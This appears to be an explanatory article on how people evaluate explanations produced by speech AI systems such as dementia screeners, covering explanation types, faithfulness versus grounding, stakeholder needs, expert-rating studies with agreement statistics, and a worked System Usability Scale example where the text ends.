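# Human evaluation of explanations for speech AI

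## Speech AI, its explanations and the people who judge its outputs

Speech AI is software that takes recorded or live speech and produces something a person can act on, such as a transcript, a health score or a warning that the voice is synthetic. Many of these systems also show an explanation, meaning anything displayed with the output to show why the system gave it. Researchers evaluate these explanations with people to learn whether the explanations help the recipient tell a right output from a wrong one. The recipient may be a neurologist, an emergency dispatcher, a call-centre agent or the speaker. The literature calls all of them stakeholders, meaning people who must act on an output, are accountable for it or are affected by its result.

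### What the systems produce

The most familiar output is a transcript of speech. In a clinic, a second model may condense the transcript of a consultation into a draft note for the doctor to sign. The errors are in the wording, but they can matter a good deal, as when fifteen milligrams becomes fifty or a "not" disappears.

A health screening score uses a person's speech to estimate how likely they are to have a condition. In a typical case, *Evaluating Spoken Language as a Biomarker for Automated Screening of Cognitive Impairment* (2025) trained models on 291 recordings from DementiaBank, a research archive, then tested the best one, without retraining, on 22 recordings from a different cohort, language and setting. Speakers in such studies often describe a drawing for one to three minutes. Some systems report a probability, and others report a low, medium or high risk.

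Call centres use emotion labels, which tag a caller with an emotional state such as angry or calm. Emergency services can use software that analyses live calls and alerts the dispatcher to a probable cardiac arrest. Banks and others that identify people by voice may use a detector that warns when the voice on the line is probably computer-generated.

All of these systems work from a few physical properties of sound. *Explainability for Speech Models* (Fucci, Savoldi and colleagues, 2024) lists three: time, intensity (heard as loudness) and frequency (heard as pitch, which depends on how fast the vocal cords vibrate). A pause is a silence within a stretch of speech, and speaking rate is the number of words or syllables per minute. These features carry meaning that a plain transcript loses. Fucci and colleagues give the example of "You got the joke right" and "You got the joke, right?", which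 differ only in pause and melody when spoken.

A spectrogram plots a sound's energy as colour, with time running from left to right and frequency from bottom to top. A held vowel appears as a stack of horizontal bands, an "s" as a smear near the top, and a pause as an empty column. Many speech models take spectrograms as input, which is one reason explanations are often presented as marks on a spectrogram.

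### Forms of explanation

A saliency map marks the parts of the input that most affected the output, usually as a bright overlay on the spectrogram. *The Unheard Alternative* (2025) gives an example from speech translation. A model translates "I was curious about that, too" into a language where "curious" has a masculine and a feminine form, so it must choose one. An ordinary saliency map shows which parts of the audio mattered for producing the word at all. A contrastive map shows which parts mattered for choosing the feminine form over the masculine.

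Explanations shown as words are easier to read than those shown as patches of colour. In *Explaining Speech Classification Models via Word-Level Audio Segments and Paralinguistic Features*, Pastor and colleagues (2023) use automatic transcription to cut a recording at word boundaries, then score the audio for each word. If a voice assistant takes "turn the lights up" as a request for more brightness, the display might highlight "up".

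Feature attribution gives each word or voice feature a number for how far it pushed the output up or down. SHAP, a common method, is additive. As Röber, Goedhart and Birbil (2024), in *Clinicians' Voice*, explain, it starts from the average prediction in the data, and the feature scores carry it from there to the prediction for the individual. Suppose a model's average dementia score is 0.40, and for one patient long pauses add 0.25, slow speech adds 0.10 and a varied vocabulary subtracts 0.05. The patient's score is then

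0.40 + 0.25 + 0.10 − 0.05 = 0.70.

The numbers describe how this model arrived at its score, but they are not evidence that pauses are a good indicator of dementia. Another model might weigh the same pauses differently. Röber and colleagues interviewed eleven clinicians in the Netherlands and thought that the simplicity people praise in such scores can also make them hard to believe.

An explanation can also be a sound. For example, a fake-voice detector might play back the half-second of speech that triggered its warning. *Listenable Maps for Audio Classifiers* (2024) describes a method that produces audible explanations for models that take spectrograms as input. Participants in its user study preferred these explanations, on average, to the alternatives. Preference is a weak test, since people can like a clip that doesn't help them catch a mistake.

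A counterfactual explanation is a changed version of the input that would have received a different output. For an emotion label, this can be the same sentence in a higher or faster voice, which the model would have labeled happy instead of sad. In *Towards Relatable Explainable AI with the Perceptual Process*, Zhang and Lim (2021) had people think aloud while they used counterfactual voices, saliency maps and named cues to judge vocal emotion. One participant who heard a counterfactual without a saliency map or named cues had less information about where and how the voices differed.

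Language models have made written rationales common. For example, a rationale might read: "The speaker hesitated before everyday nouns and often said 'thing', which suggests trouble finding words." *ADReasoner* (2026), a system that detects Alzheimer's disease from speech, produces this kind of reasoning along with its prediction.

The last item in this list is the confidence mark, such as a transcript that prints "fifteen" in grey because "fifty" was nearly as likely. It belongs here only loosely, because it shows how sure the system is but not why. Clinicians do ask for it. Röber and colleagues cite an earlier study in which researchers concluded from ten interviews that a prediction should come with a certainty score.

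Developers do not use these forms equally. In October 2026, *Bridging Neural Representations and Symbolic Semantics in Audio Classification* (2026) still described many explanations of audio models as visual or numerical, even though researchers had proposed audible heat maps years earlier.

### Why sound is harder to explain than an image

Most saliency methods come from image recognition, where the reader can see what the highlight covers. A radiologist can recognise a tumour highlighted by a heat map on a chest scan, but an untrained person cannot recognise the sound behind a bright patch between two and three kilohertz, a second and a half into a recording. Ebraheem and colleagues (2026) make this comparison in *Explainable and Interpretable AI for Voice and Speech Analysis in Clinical Care* and add that a speaker's characteristics usually spread over many frequency bands, so there is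 often no compact region to mark. Even a well-placed mark does not explain why the region mattered.

Speech often contains no distinct object for an explanation to highlight. *Phoneme Discretized Saliency Maps for Explainable Detection of AI-Generated Voice* (2024) notes that image studies mostly deal with clearly defined objects. It creates an audio equivalent by adding short bursts of noise to clean speech and training a model to detect them, so the correct place for the highlight is known exactly. This is harder to establish for a cloned voice, because the signs of cloning may run through the whole utterance.

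Checking an explanation of a speech model's output also takes time. A person can compare a heat map with a photograph at a glance, but to check a marked part of a recording they have to find it and listen again, perhaps with some context on either side. This is tolerable for a three-minute recording of someone describing a picture, but there is no opportunity to do it during a live emergency call.

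Sources differ on whether clinicians can read spectrograms. *Diagrammatization and Abduction to Improve AI Interpretability* (2023), a study of heart-sound diagnosis, states that clinicians are not trained to read spectrograms and that saliency maps on them are too technical. Ebraheem and colleagues write that speech-language pathologists and audiologists are trained to read them. Both can be right because they describe different clinicians, so a result from one profession does not carry over to another. Lay users can misread even the colour bar of a saliency map, which one of Zhang and Lim's participants took for a trace of the speaker's tone.

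Developers can make the marks coarser so that they are easier to read, but researchers disagree about how much accuracy to give up for this. Another version in the heart-sound study adds up importance over all frequencies and shows only which moments mattered, and Pastor and colleagues attach importance to whole words. Fucci and colleagues object to building the explanation on words from the start. Speech models work on frames of a few hundredths of a second, or on raw samples at a rate of perhaps 16,000 a second, and nobody knows whether a given model relies on stretches longer or shorter than a word. Fucci and colleagues would therefore compute importance at the finest level and then add it up into words for the reader.

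Some features cannot be translated into plain terms at all. Many speech models use mel-frequency cepstral coefficients (MFCCs), a compact set of numbers that summarises the shape of the spectrum. *A systematic review of explainable artificial intelligence methods* (Shankar, Goh and colleagues, 2025) gives "MFCC coefficient 7" as an example of an explanation that a doctor can't act on. No one can hear coefficient 7 in a patient's voice, whereas a doctor can listen for more pauses, slower speech and heavier use of pronouns in the next conversation.

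### Plausibility, faithfulness and grounding

Three properties of an explanation are easy to confuse. Plausibility is how sensible the explanation seems to a person. Faithfulness is how accurately it describes what produced the model's output. Grounding is whether its claims about the recording are true.

A rationale can be plausible and grounded but still unfaithful, as an invented case shows. A screening model flags a recording as probable dementia, and its written rationale is that the speaker paused for a long time before several ordinary nouns. The neurologist finds this plausible because such pauses fit the word-finding trouble of Alzheimer's disease. She replays the clip and hears the pauses, so the rationale is also grounded. However, the hospital recorded its patients on one machine and its healthy volunteers on another, and the model has learned to react to the hum of the first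 machine. Filtering out the hum lowers the score, but shortening the pauses does not change it. The rationale is therefore unfaithful, and the neurologist could not have discovered this by checking the pauses.

The opposite failure occurs when a model works from an automatic transcript. If the transcript contains the word "thing", which the speaker never said, and that word raises the score, a display that highlights it is faithful but ungrounded. Transcription errors can be common. Only three of the 13 studies of speech and cognitive decline that Shankar and colleagues reviewed reported the word error rate of their transcripts, and it was between 31 and 34 per cent, or roughly one error for every three words spoken.

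An explanation that cited the hum would be faithful and grounded, but most neurologists would find it absurd. It would still be the most useful explanation, because they would know from it to discard the score.

Hence a high plausibility rating from an expert is weak evidence of grounding or faithfulness. Stakeholders can test grounding by listening. Testing faithfulness is work for developers, because it requires access to the model to alter the input and observe the output. In research on dementia and speech, according to *Behind the [MASK]* (2026), most studies have looked at whether explanations are clinically plausible or useful, and some have found that quirks in the recordings and their preparation can shape the explanations. The humming machine is a simple example of that problem.

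### The people who act on the outputs

An explanation that is useful to one of these people may be worthless to another, because they make different decisions, have different amounts of time and fear different mistakes. In the table, a false alarm is an output that reports a problem where there is none, and a miss is an output that fails to report a real problem. The times are rough estimates and will vary between clinics, cities and firms.

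| Stakeholder | Decision | Time available | Cost of a false alarm | Cost of a miss | How the right answer becomes known |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurologist | Whether a speech score warrants further tests or supports a diagnosis | Minutes in an appointment, weeks for the full work-up | Needless scans, a frightened patient | Late treatment and planning | Cognitive tests, imaging, follow-up over months or years |
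| Primary care physician | Whether to refer the patient | A few minutes | An unneeded referral, a longer queue for others | The patient goes home without a referral | The specialist's report; often nothing for patients who stay unreferred |
| Speech-language pathologist | How severe a disorder is and what to treat | A session, with time to replay | Therapy for the wrong problem | A treatable problem persists | Ratings by several trained listeners, examination of the larynx, response to therapy |
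| Emergency dispatcher | Whether to treat the call as a cardiac arrest | Seconds | An ambulance leaves another call waiting | Resuscitation starts late, and the patient may die | The crew's findings and the hospital record |
| Call-centre agent | Whether to change tone, or to challenge a caller's identity | Seconds | An honest caller faces suspicion | A fraudster gets through, or an angry customer leaves | A second identity check or a fraud inquiry; for emotion, only the caller's own account |
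| Supervisor | Whether to review a call, coach an agent or mark one down | Minutes per call, with replay | An unfair mark on someone's record | Poor handling continues | A second listener, a complaint; sometimes no agreed answer exists |
| Patient | Whether to accept a result and seek care | Hours or days | Worry, unneeded appointments | False reassurance | A later diagnosis |

The last column determines what researchers can measure. They can count how often people follow a wrong output or override a right one only if they know which outputs were wrong. For a transcript, they can replay the audio. For dementia, they may have to wait years, and in ordinary care doctors tend to investigate only the patients the system flagged, so the cases it missed stay hidden. Emotion labels are hard to check because the "right" label is usually just what other listeners said.

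How often each kind of error occurs depends on how common the disease is where the system is used. ADReasoner reports 81 per cent accuracy on test recordings from the Pitt Corpus, which Ebraheem and colleagues count as holding 253 people with Alzheimer's disease and 247 without. In primary care, a much smaller share of patients have the disease. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 older patients have it and that a system classifies 80 per cent of each group correctly. It finds 40 of the 50 and raises a false alarm on 190 of the other 950, so 190 of its 230 positive results, or 83 per cent, are wrong. A physician in that clinic mostly needs help rejecting positive results, and a rationale that makes every one of them sound reasonable hinders her.

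Many experts can also form a judgement of their own. For *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?*, Sporsem, Finserås and colleagues (2026) spent 18 months with a team whose software predicts cerebral palsy from videos of infants. The clinicians became willing to trust the software once they could compare its predictions in detail with their own assessments, and a simple graph of the prediction helped them more than technical accounts of the model. The study covered only three clinicians and nine infants and did not involve speech, but it suggests asking, for each row of the table, what the person can compare the system's output with. A speech-language pathologist can listen and reach her own rating before she looks at the system's. A dispatcher has the caller's words but little time to weigh them against an alert. A neurologist can compare the score with a whole examination, while the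 patient has almost nothing to compare it with.

### Three levels of evaluation

Researchers sort tests of explanations by a three-level scheme from *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017). Its guiding rule is that the evaluation should match the claim.

In application-grounded evaluation, real users perform the real task. For example, primary care physicians might review recordings from the kind of patients they treat, some with an explanation and some with only the output, and decide whom to refer. This level of evaluation is the most expensive and the most directly relevant to actual use.

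Human-grounded evaluation tests explanations with people, usually lay participants, on a simplified task. Participants might listen to ten-second clips, look at a saliency map and guess which emotion the model will predict. Such a study can show that people understand a form of explanation, but not that a dispatcher would use it during an emergency call.

Functionally-grounded evaluation involves no people. To test faithfulness, a researcher may silence the part of a recording that the explanation marks and measure how far the model's score falls. For written rationales, it is now common to have a language model grade them. ADReasoner did this on four dimensions and averaged the grades. Such grades are one model's assessment of another model's prose, and a fluent rationale for a wrong diagnosis could score well.

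Gambetti, Han and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on Human-Centered Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods*, apply the scheme to medicine and call its third level "proxy" evaluation. For patient safety, they advise against lay participants in medical studies and prefer domain experts on real tasks. This advice fits a tool for neurologists better than it fits speech AI as a whole, because some users of speech AI are lay people. A patient who reads her own screening result is a real user on a real task, and so is a customer who is told that the voice on the phone may be fake. The level of a study depends on whether its participants resemble the eventual users, so credentials matter only to the extent that those users have them.

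### What reviews of the field have found

The review by Ebraheem and colleagues is the broadest for clinical speech. They searched six databases in February 2025 for papers published since 2015 and narrowed 1,426 records to 30 studies, on conditions that include voice disorders, Parkinson's disease, dementia, schizophrenia, depression and brain injury. None of the 30 explicitly reported a formal evaluation of its explanations by clinicians, speech-language pathologists or other stakeholders, although about half had at least one author from a clinical or other non-technical field.

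The studies did little evaluation without people either. Six tested their results on external data. One, on stuttering, compared the highlighted moments with labels made by non-clinical annotators. Ten noted that the explanation resembled earlier findings in the literature, which is evidence only of plausibility, and twelve presented it with neither a quantitative check nor such a comparison. The models being explained were often unreliable. Of the 25 studies whose predictions the reviewers could assess for bias, 23 had a high risk of it in their evaluation, and in six the reviewers found data leakage, where information from the test recordings gets into training. A faithful explanation of such a model would describe the peculiarities of a dataset.

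The review's count of zero applies only to deep learning on clinical audio. It excludes older statistical models, systems that use only transcripts, and everything outside health care, including call centres and fake-voice detection. Zhang and Lim's think-aloud study of vocal emotion shows that some human testing existed outside that scope. The review also excludes preprints, papers in languages other than English and anything published after the search. The reviewers did not register their protocol, and their paper is inconsistent about how many people selected the studies. According to the limitations section, a single reviewer selected the studies and extracted the data, but according to the methods section, a second reviewer verified the first screening and two reviewers assessed the full texts. If the limitations section is right, the review is more likely to have missed a relevant study.

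Another review gives a slightly different count. Shankar and colleagues searched until May 2025 and looked only at cognitive decline, but included older statistical models, transcripts and preprints. Among 13 studies they report three user studies, two with medical professionals and one with a mixed group. They contradict this elsewhere by saying that 12 of the 13 did not involve clinicians, patients or other end users in design or evaluation. Medical professionals clearly did rate the explanations of at least one system, a 2025 one by Ntampakis and colleagues. Direct evidence for clinical speech up to early 2025 therefore comes from a handful of studies at most.

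User testing is uncommon in research on explanations generally, though not this uncommon. Röber and colleagues cite one review of more than 300 papers in which about 20 per cent evaluated their explanations with users, and another of 512 articles in which almost 60 per cent did no evaluation at all. At a rate of one in five, Ebraheem and colleagues would have found six such studies among their 30. Other areas of health care have many more user studies. Donoso-Guzmán, Kacafírková and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare*, collected 82 in a May 2024 search, and Gambetti and colleagues collected 31 on clinical decision support. Both teams selected papers because they involved users, so their totals show that such studies are feasible but not how common they are. The studies also tend to be small, and those in Gambetti and colleagues'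 set typically had fewer than 25 clinicians. Explanations in that set generally raised clinicians' trust and diagnostic confidence, although higher confidence helps only when the output is right. They also often added to clinicians' mental effort.

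## Expert ratings of explanation quality

Most of the direct human evidence on explanations for clinical speech systems comes from expert ratings. Clinicians read a set of explanations and rate their quality, usually on a scale from 1 to 5. The method requires no patients and no change to how a clinic runs. It does not fit neatly into Doshi-Velez and Kim's three levels of evaluation, because the raters may be the people who would use the system, but rating explanations is not part of their job.

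### The steps of a rating study

Researchers first choose cases, meaning recordings for which the system has produced an output. They can take the whole test set, a random sample, a sample balanced by diagnosis, or only the cases the system got right. This choice limits what the study can show. For example, if raters see only correct outputs, the study cannot show how they would respond to incorrect ones.

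The system then generates an explanation for each case. Many teams also produce a second explanation, using either an older method or the same system with a component removed, so that the experts can compare the two.

The researchers then blind the experts to information that could sway their ratings, such as the true diagnosis, the system's prediction, the method behind each explanation and the other raters' scores. The prediction is the hardest to hide because experts can infer it from a rationale that lists vague pronouns and trouble finding words, even without the label.

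The experts then score each explanation on named criteria, or pick the better of two. Small differences in how people interpret the rating question can change the scores. Schuff, Adel and colleagues (2022), in *Challenges in Explanation Quality Evaluation*, had 75 crowd workers rate systems that answer written questions and explain their answers. One participant assumed every answer was incorrect until proven correct, and another could just as reasonably have assumed the opposite. Whether the experts can play the recording also matters, because without it they can check an explanation only against the transcript.

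If at least two experts rate the same cases, the researchers can work out how far they agree. The plain percentage of matching verdicts can mislead, because two people who approve nearly everything will match nearly every time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is how often two raters would match if each kept their own proportion of approvals but assigned them at random. It is 0.50 if both approve half the cases, and 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82 if both approve 90 per cent. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. For scores on a scale, researchers often use the intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC), which is roughly the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between the explanations rather than between the raters.

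### Neurologists' ratings of a dementia screener

The largest of these studies, *Explainable and Generalisable LLM-based Cognitive Decline Detection with Spontaneous Speech* (Cui, Wu and colleagues, 2026), covers 327 recordings from two Chinese datasets. It adapts Kimi-Audio, a language model that takes in raw sound, to classify speakers as having normal cognition, mild cognitive impairment or dementia-level impairment, and to write a paragraph of explanation. For one of the datasets, PUTH-AD, 166 people each named animals, described two pictures and talked about themselves for three minutes. The pictures were the Cookie Theft, a kitchen scene that clinicians have long used to test language, and a New Year dinner.

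Five neurologists from a Beijing hospital where several of the authors work rated the explanations. For each sample, a neurologist could play the recording and read the transcript before scoring the explanation from 1 to 5 on two criteria. The mean score was 4.36 for clinical relevance, which was whether the text identified features of speech associated with cognitive decline. It was 4.71 for "evidence faithfulness", which was whether the recording supported the statements in the text.

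Despite its name, the second criterion measures grounding, because the neurologists checked the text against the recording, not against the model. The model's training doesn't ensure faithfulness either. Cui and colleagues used Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google model, to write 1,393 explanations, then trained Kimi-Audio to imitate them. For each explanation, Gemini received the recording, a description of how people with Alzheimer's disease tend to speak, and the dataset's label for that person, and was told to explain why the label applied. Kimi-Audio therefore learned to write justifications like those Gemini produced for answers it had been given. The classification comes from a separate output layer. That layer and the text share an internal representation and may draw on the same cues, but the ratings don't test whether they do.

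The classifier itself was often wrong. When the team trained a separate model for each task, accuracy on the four PUTH-AD tasks ran from 0.51 to 0.64. The neurologists rated explanations from a different version, which the team had trained jointly on several datasets:

| Recordings | Accuracy of the jointly trained model |
|---|---|
| PUTH-AD, naming animals | 0.54 |
| PUTH-AD, New Year dinner picture | 0.55 |
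| PUTH-AD, Cookie Theft picture | 0.58 |
| PUTH-AD, talking about oneself | 0.63 |
| PUTH-AD, majority vote over the four tasks | 0.70 |
| NCMMSC-AD, the other Chinese dataset | 0.84 |

These figures are averages over five training runs, and the rated explanations came from one of the five, so the figures give only an estimate of how many explanations accompanied a wrong output. The PUTH-AD test set has 52 people and so 208 recordings, which leaves 119 of the 327 from the other dataset. At these accuracies, about 108 of the 327 outputs, or a third, would have been wrong.

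Even if every explanation of a correct output had received a perfect 5 for evidence faithfulness, the 108 explanations of wrong outputs would have needed an average of about 4.1 to produce the overall mean of 4.71. The same calculation for clinical relevance gives a minimum of about 3.1. The neurologists therefore generally found the text well supported by the recording even when the category was wrong. Some of the errors may lie in the labels, since the PUTH-AD categories come from cut-offs on two short cognitive tests and not from a full diagnosis, but mislabelling is unlikely to account for errors in a third of the outputs.

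Clinical relevance ratings tended to be lower when the model had misclassified the speaker. Cui and colleagues plot this difference without giving the two means in the text, and they report no such difference for evidence faithfulness. They suggest that a poor explanation could alert a clinician to a doubtful prediction. That is possible, but a difference between group averages can be too small to help with any one patient. The layout of the rating page may also have contributed to the difference. The same neurologist scored both explanations, and Gemini's, which was written from the true label, appeared above Kimi-Audio's. The neurologists did not have the label, but when the model was wrong, they could read an argument for the right category before reading one for another category.

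Neurologists rated Gemini's explanations highly, even though the model was poor at classifying the recordings itself. The explanations, which Gemini wrote after being given the correct label, scored 4.56 for relevance and 4.70 for evidence faithfulness, and the neurologists changed little when invited to correct them. When Gemini was given six labelled examples and asked to classify recordings, it was right on 39 per cent of the NCMMSC-AD test set, where guessing among three categories would give about 33 per cent. On the four PUTH-AD tasks, its accuracy ranged from 27 to 46 per cent.

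Only one neurologist assessed each sample, so the study has no measure of agreement between raters. Readers can't tell from the averages whether some neurologists rated more leniently than others.

### Two physicians and a kappa of 0.85

In *From Black-Box to Clinical Insight*, Haghbin, Rashidi and colleagues (2026) had two people rate each case. Their screening model uses sound, transcript and age to classify recordings of up to 30 seconds. To explain an output, the system computes SHAP scores for the words in the transcript and adds measures such as vocabulary range and clause length. A language model then turns these into a short clinical report in four stages. The report covers only the language side, and Haghbin and colleagues leave the acoustic side for later work.

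Two primary care physicians reviewed reports on 70 English recordings, balanced by diagnosis, age, sex and education, without seeing the predicted label, the true diagnosis or each other's ratings. But the model had classified all 70 recordings correctly, so the physicians rated no reports on wrong predictions. A clinic using the model would see many wrong predictions, because its F1 score, which combines missed cases and false alarms into one figure, was 72 per cent.

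They agreed on 98 per cent of cases, with a kappa of 0.85. The formula gives the chance agreement that these two figures imply, here called c:

0.85 = (0.98 − c) / (1 − c), so c = 0.13 / 0.15 ≈ 0.87

Chance agreement is that high only if nearly all the reports received the same verdict, presumably approval. If there were two possible verdicts and the physicians gave the more common one at about the same rate, that rate was roughly 93 per cent.

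The figures must be rounded, because 98 per cent of 70 reports is 68.6. One breakdown that comes close is 66 reports that both physicians approved, three that both rejected and one on which they disagreed. That gives 98.6 per cent agreement, chance agreement of 0.90 and a kappa of 0.85. Kappa here depends almost entirely on the three rejections. If one physician had approved one of them, it would have dropped to 0.65.

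It is also unclear what the physicians agreed about. Haghbin and colleagues first describe the 98 per cent as agreement between the physicians, but in the next paragraph they refer to high agreement between the physicians and the generated reports. They do not give the question the physicians answered or the number of reports that passed. If the physicians judged whether each report fitted the speaker, a high kappa means that they usually reached the same conclusion, possibly for the same bad reason.

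Five other clinicians, three in primary care and two neurologists, tried the interface and gave it 82 out of 100 on the System Usability Scale, a standard questionnaire that measures how easy a tool is to use but not whether it is correct.

### Comparing one explanation with another

Experts often find it easier to choose between two explanations than to score one. In *Advancing Alzheimer Disease Prediction With Large Language Model–Based Linguistic Feature Analysis*, Hsu, Hwang and colleagues (2026) had two neurologists make such choices. Their system has GPT-4 score a transcript from 1 to 7 on readability, fluency, richness of detail and use of expected keywords, and give reasons for each score. The neurologists compared its explanations with those from an earlier GPT-4 method that comments only on fluency. They read both explanations for 54 cases, in random order and without knowing which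 method had produced each one. One neurologist preferred the new method in 53 cases and the old one in one case. The other preferred the new method in 36 cases and the old one in nine, and called the remaining nine ties.

Hsu and colleagues call this strong agreement. Both neurologists favoured the same method overall, but they agreed much less about individual cases. They gave the same answer on only 35 to 37 of the 54, depending on which case the first neurologist answered differently from the rest. Because the first neurologist gave almost the same answer every time, chance agreement is 0.66 and kappa lies between −0.03 and 0.08. A kappa near zero usually suggests that raters largely disagree, which would be the wrong conclusion here. Similarly, the 0.85 in the study by Haghbin and colleagues is less reassuring than it sounds. When verdicts are this lopsided, readers need the full table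 showing how the raters' answers matched up.

The raters did not see the names of the methods, but they could still see differences in style. One method's text made general remarks about fluency, while the other's gave a score under each of four headings. Raters who preferred the fuller text may have done so because it was more complete. Gemini, which Hsu and colleagues also used as a judge, showed this pattern, favouring the new method in 52 of 54 cases for coverage of features but in only 38 for evidence from the transcript. The test also used only cases that both methods had classified correctly, which kept the comparison fair but excluded every case in which a good-looking explanation could have done harm.

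In this system, GPT-4 writes its explanation first, and a small neural network then classifies the speaker using numerical versions of the transcript and the explanation. On a test set where about half the speakers had the disease, the network was right 92 per cent of the time with both, 77 per cent with the transcript alone and 58 per cent with the explanation alone. The explanation clearly helps when combined with the transcript, but neither neurologist could have judged from reading it how the network uses it.

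Comparing versions of a system can also show which part of it experts are responding to. *Diagnosis of Dysarthria Severity and Explanation Generation Using XAI-Enhanced CLINIC-GENIE* (Kim, Lee and Koo, 2026) studies dysarthria, a disorder of speech movement, in people who have had a stroke. Patients repeat syllables such as "pa-ta-ka" as fast as they can. CLINIC, the classifier, grades the severity, and GENIE uses GPT-4o to write an explanation from twelve measurements that a speech-language pathologist would recognise, such as syllable rate and the regularity of pauses. Three certified pathologists listened to recordings of twelve people, four at each severity level, and then rated the "fidelity" of explanations from six versions of the system. Fidelity here means how well the explanation matches the patient's actual symptoms, so it is again closer to grounding than to faithfulness.

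| What GPT-4o received | Mean fidelity (1 to 5) |
|---|---|
| The twelve measurements | 3.81 |
| The same, plus CLINIC's severity grade | 4.86 |
| The same, plus similar past patients | 4.89 |
| The same, plus Shapley values showing how each measurement affected the grade | 4.94 |

Nearly all the improvement came from telling GPT-4o how severe the disorder was. Adding the Shapley values, the only input that describes the classifier's reasoning, raised the average rating by 0.05. Three pathologists each rated twelve patients, giving 36 ratings per version, so this gain amounts to about two points in total. By then, ratings had little room to rise. For relevance, every version averaged between 4.89 and 5.00, including the one given only the measurements.

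Kim and colleagues acknowledge that the explanation mainly covers the twelve measurements and leaves the classifier's two deep-learning branches largely unexplained. An expert cannot detect that omission by listening to the patient. If the twelve people came from the test set, the pathologists also saw at most four wrong grades, because CLINIC graded every healthy and severe speaker in that set correctly and could only have been wrong about the four in the middle group.

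### Faults that experts find

Experts are most informative when they say what is wrong. In *AI-based Cognitive-linguistic Features for Dementia Assessment in Picture Description*, Xu, Kadambi and colleagues (2026) had Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a language model from 2024, read transcripts of people describing the Cookie Theft picture. The model scored seven aspects of each description from 0 (normal) to 3 (severe) and quoted the transcript to support its scores. Eight speech-language pathologists reviewed its output for ten people and rated how much they agreed, adding a short reason when they disagreed. The pathologists could see each person's diagnosis and score on a standard cognitive test.

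Mean agreement was 3.99 out of 5, lower than in the studies above. It averaged 4.3 for the four healthy speakers and 3.8 for the six with probable Alzheimer's disease. The lowest figure, 3.25, was for a patient with fairly mild impairment. Ten cases are too few to establish a pattern, but it is most important to show that a screening tool works for people with mild impairment.

Several pathologists objected to how Claude handled "mental state language", meaning remarks about what the people in the picture think or feel. Claude treated the absence of such remarks as a deficit, but speakers are usually told to say everything they see, so a healthy person may never mention the mother's thoughts. They also thought Claude judged casual forms such as "outta" and "hafta" too harshly and was sometimes too lenient with speakers who could not put events in order. Claude failed to keep the seven aspects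 separate, so it could count a single fault twice.

The scores on the full dataset support two of these complaints, which came from eight people reading ten outputs. Healthy speakers averaged 1.48 on mental state language, about halfway between mild and moderate impairment, compared with 0.60 on picking out the important parts of the picture. Of the seven aspects, mental state language was the worst at separating patients from healthy speakers, and the ordering of events was the second worst.

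One of these faults also appears in a different model and language. Cui and colleagues describe a case in which Kimi-Audio placed a healthy retired person in the mild impairment group. Its explanation cited everyday phrases such as "old couple" and "that's it" as signs of decline. The speaker had said those words, so checking the quotations against the recording would not have revealed the mistake. Recognising that the phrases were not signs of decline requires someone who knows how healthy older people talk.

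A second explanation made the opposite error, praising a speaker in the dementia-level group for conveying the key information. The speaker had described the woman washing dishes as "the mother cooking" and mistaken the boy on the stool for a grandmother handing something to her son, and the explanation repeated both misdescriptions. Clinicians can catch this kind of error from the text and the picture, and they can also judge whether a report uses terms as their profession does.

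One expert's rating may not be enough to judge an explanation. Xu and colleagues report an intraclass correlation (ICC) of 0.63 and call the variation between raters moderate, but they do not say whether the figure describes one pathologist or the average of all eight. The averages and spreads they give for each of the ten samples suggest that it describes the average of all eight. If so, the ICC for a single pathologist would be a little under 0.2, and one pathologist's score would be very weak evidence of which explanations were better. The ten outputs may have been similar in quality, which lowers an ICC even when the raters are careful. The low estimate is still a reason to be wary of designs in which only one rater scores each explanation, as in the study of 327 recordings.

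### Ratings and wrong outputs

None of the five studies asked experts whether they would act on an output. Cui and colleagues told their neurologists to judge whether the text gave relevant, supported evidence for the category the model had stated, and not to judge the category itself. A neurologist could have rated the explanation of a wrong output 5 out of 5 whether she would have accepted or rejected that output in her clinic, so her decision can't be inferred from the scores.

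Expert ratings cannot test whether an explanation is faithful, even with better experts or longer training. Schuff and colleagues point out that a developer could replace the system with one that reaches its answers differently and keep the old explanation, which would be just as convincing but no longer faithful.

Opinions about helpfulness have a similar weakness. Schuff and colleagues cite a 2020 experiment by Buçinca and others in which people rated one decision aid as more helpful and trusted it more, but performed significantly better with the other. That experiment did not involve clinicians or speech, and experts may be better judges of what helps them. The rating studies of speech systems provide no evidence either way, because they recorded no decisions to compare with the ratings.

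Some of this would be easy to fix. Researchers could keep wrong outputs in the sample in the proportion the system produces them, or add some deliberately, and report numerical ratings for right and wrong outputs separately. They could have two or more experts rate at least some of the same cases. They could also add a question to the rating page asking whether the expert would accept the system's category. Cui and colleagues had most of what they needed for such a test, since about a hundred of their 327 samples had wrong outputs. They would also have needed to remove Gemini's explanation from the page and show some of the neurologists the category without any explanation.

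## Usability, workload and trust questionnaires

In a questionnaire study, people use a system and then answer questions about it, such as how easy it was to use, how much effort it took and how far they trust it. Unlike expert raters, who judge the explanation, they describe their own reactions. The method is cheap, and it is the most common way to measure trust in explainable AI, according to the 2023 literature survey *Trust, distrust, and appropriate reliance in (X)AI*.

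### The System Usability Scale

The System Usability Scale (SUS) has ten statements about a system, which users rate from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). In his retrospective, *SUS*, John Brooke recalls developing it at the Digital Equipment Corporation as a quick measure of how people perceived the computer systems they worked on. He began giving it to colleagues elsewhere in 1986.

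The odd-numbered statements are favourable and the even-numbered ones are unfavourable, so the scoring reverses half of the answers. An odd statement earns the answer minus 1, and an even statement earns 5 minus the answer. Suppose a neurologist tries a dementia screening tool and answers as follows, with the statements shortened here:

| Statement | Answer | Points |
|---|---|---|
| 1. I would like to use it often | 4 | 3 |
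| 2. It is too complex | 2 | 3 |
| 3. It is easy to use | 4 | 3 |
| 4. I would need technical support | 3 | 2 |
| 5. Its functions fit together well | 4 | 3 |
| 6. It is too inconsistent | 2 | 3 |
| 7. Most people would learn it quickly | 3 | 2 |
| 8. It is cumbersome | 2 | 3 |
| 9. I felt confident using it | 4 | 3 |
| 10. I had a lot to learn first | 3 | 2 |

The points add up to 27. Multiplying by 2.5 puts the total on a scale from 0 to 100:

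27 × 2.5 = 67.5

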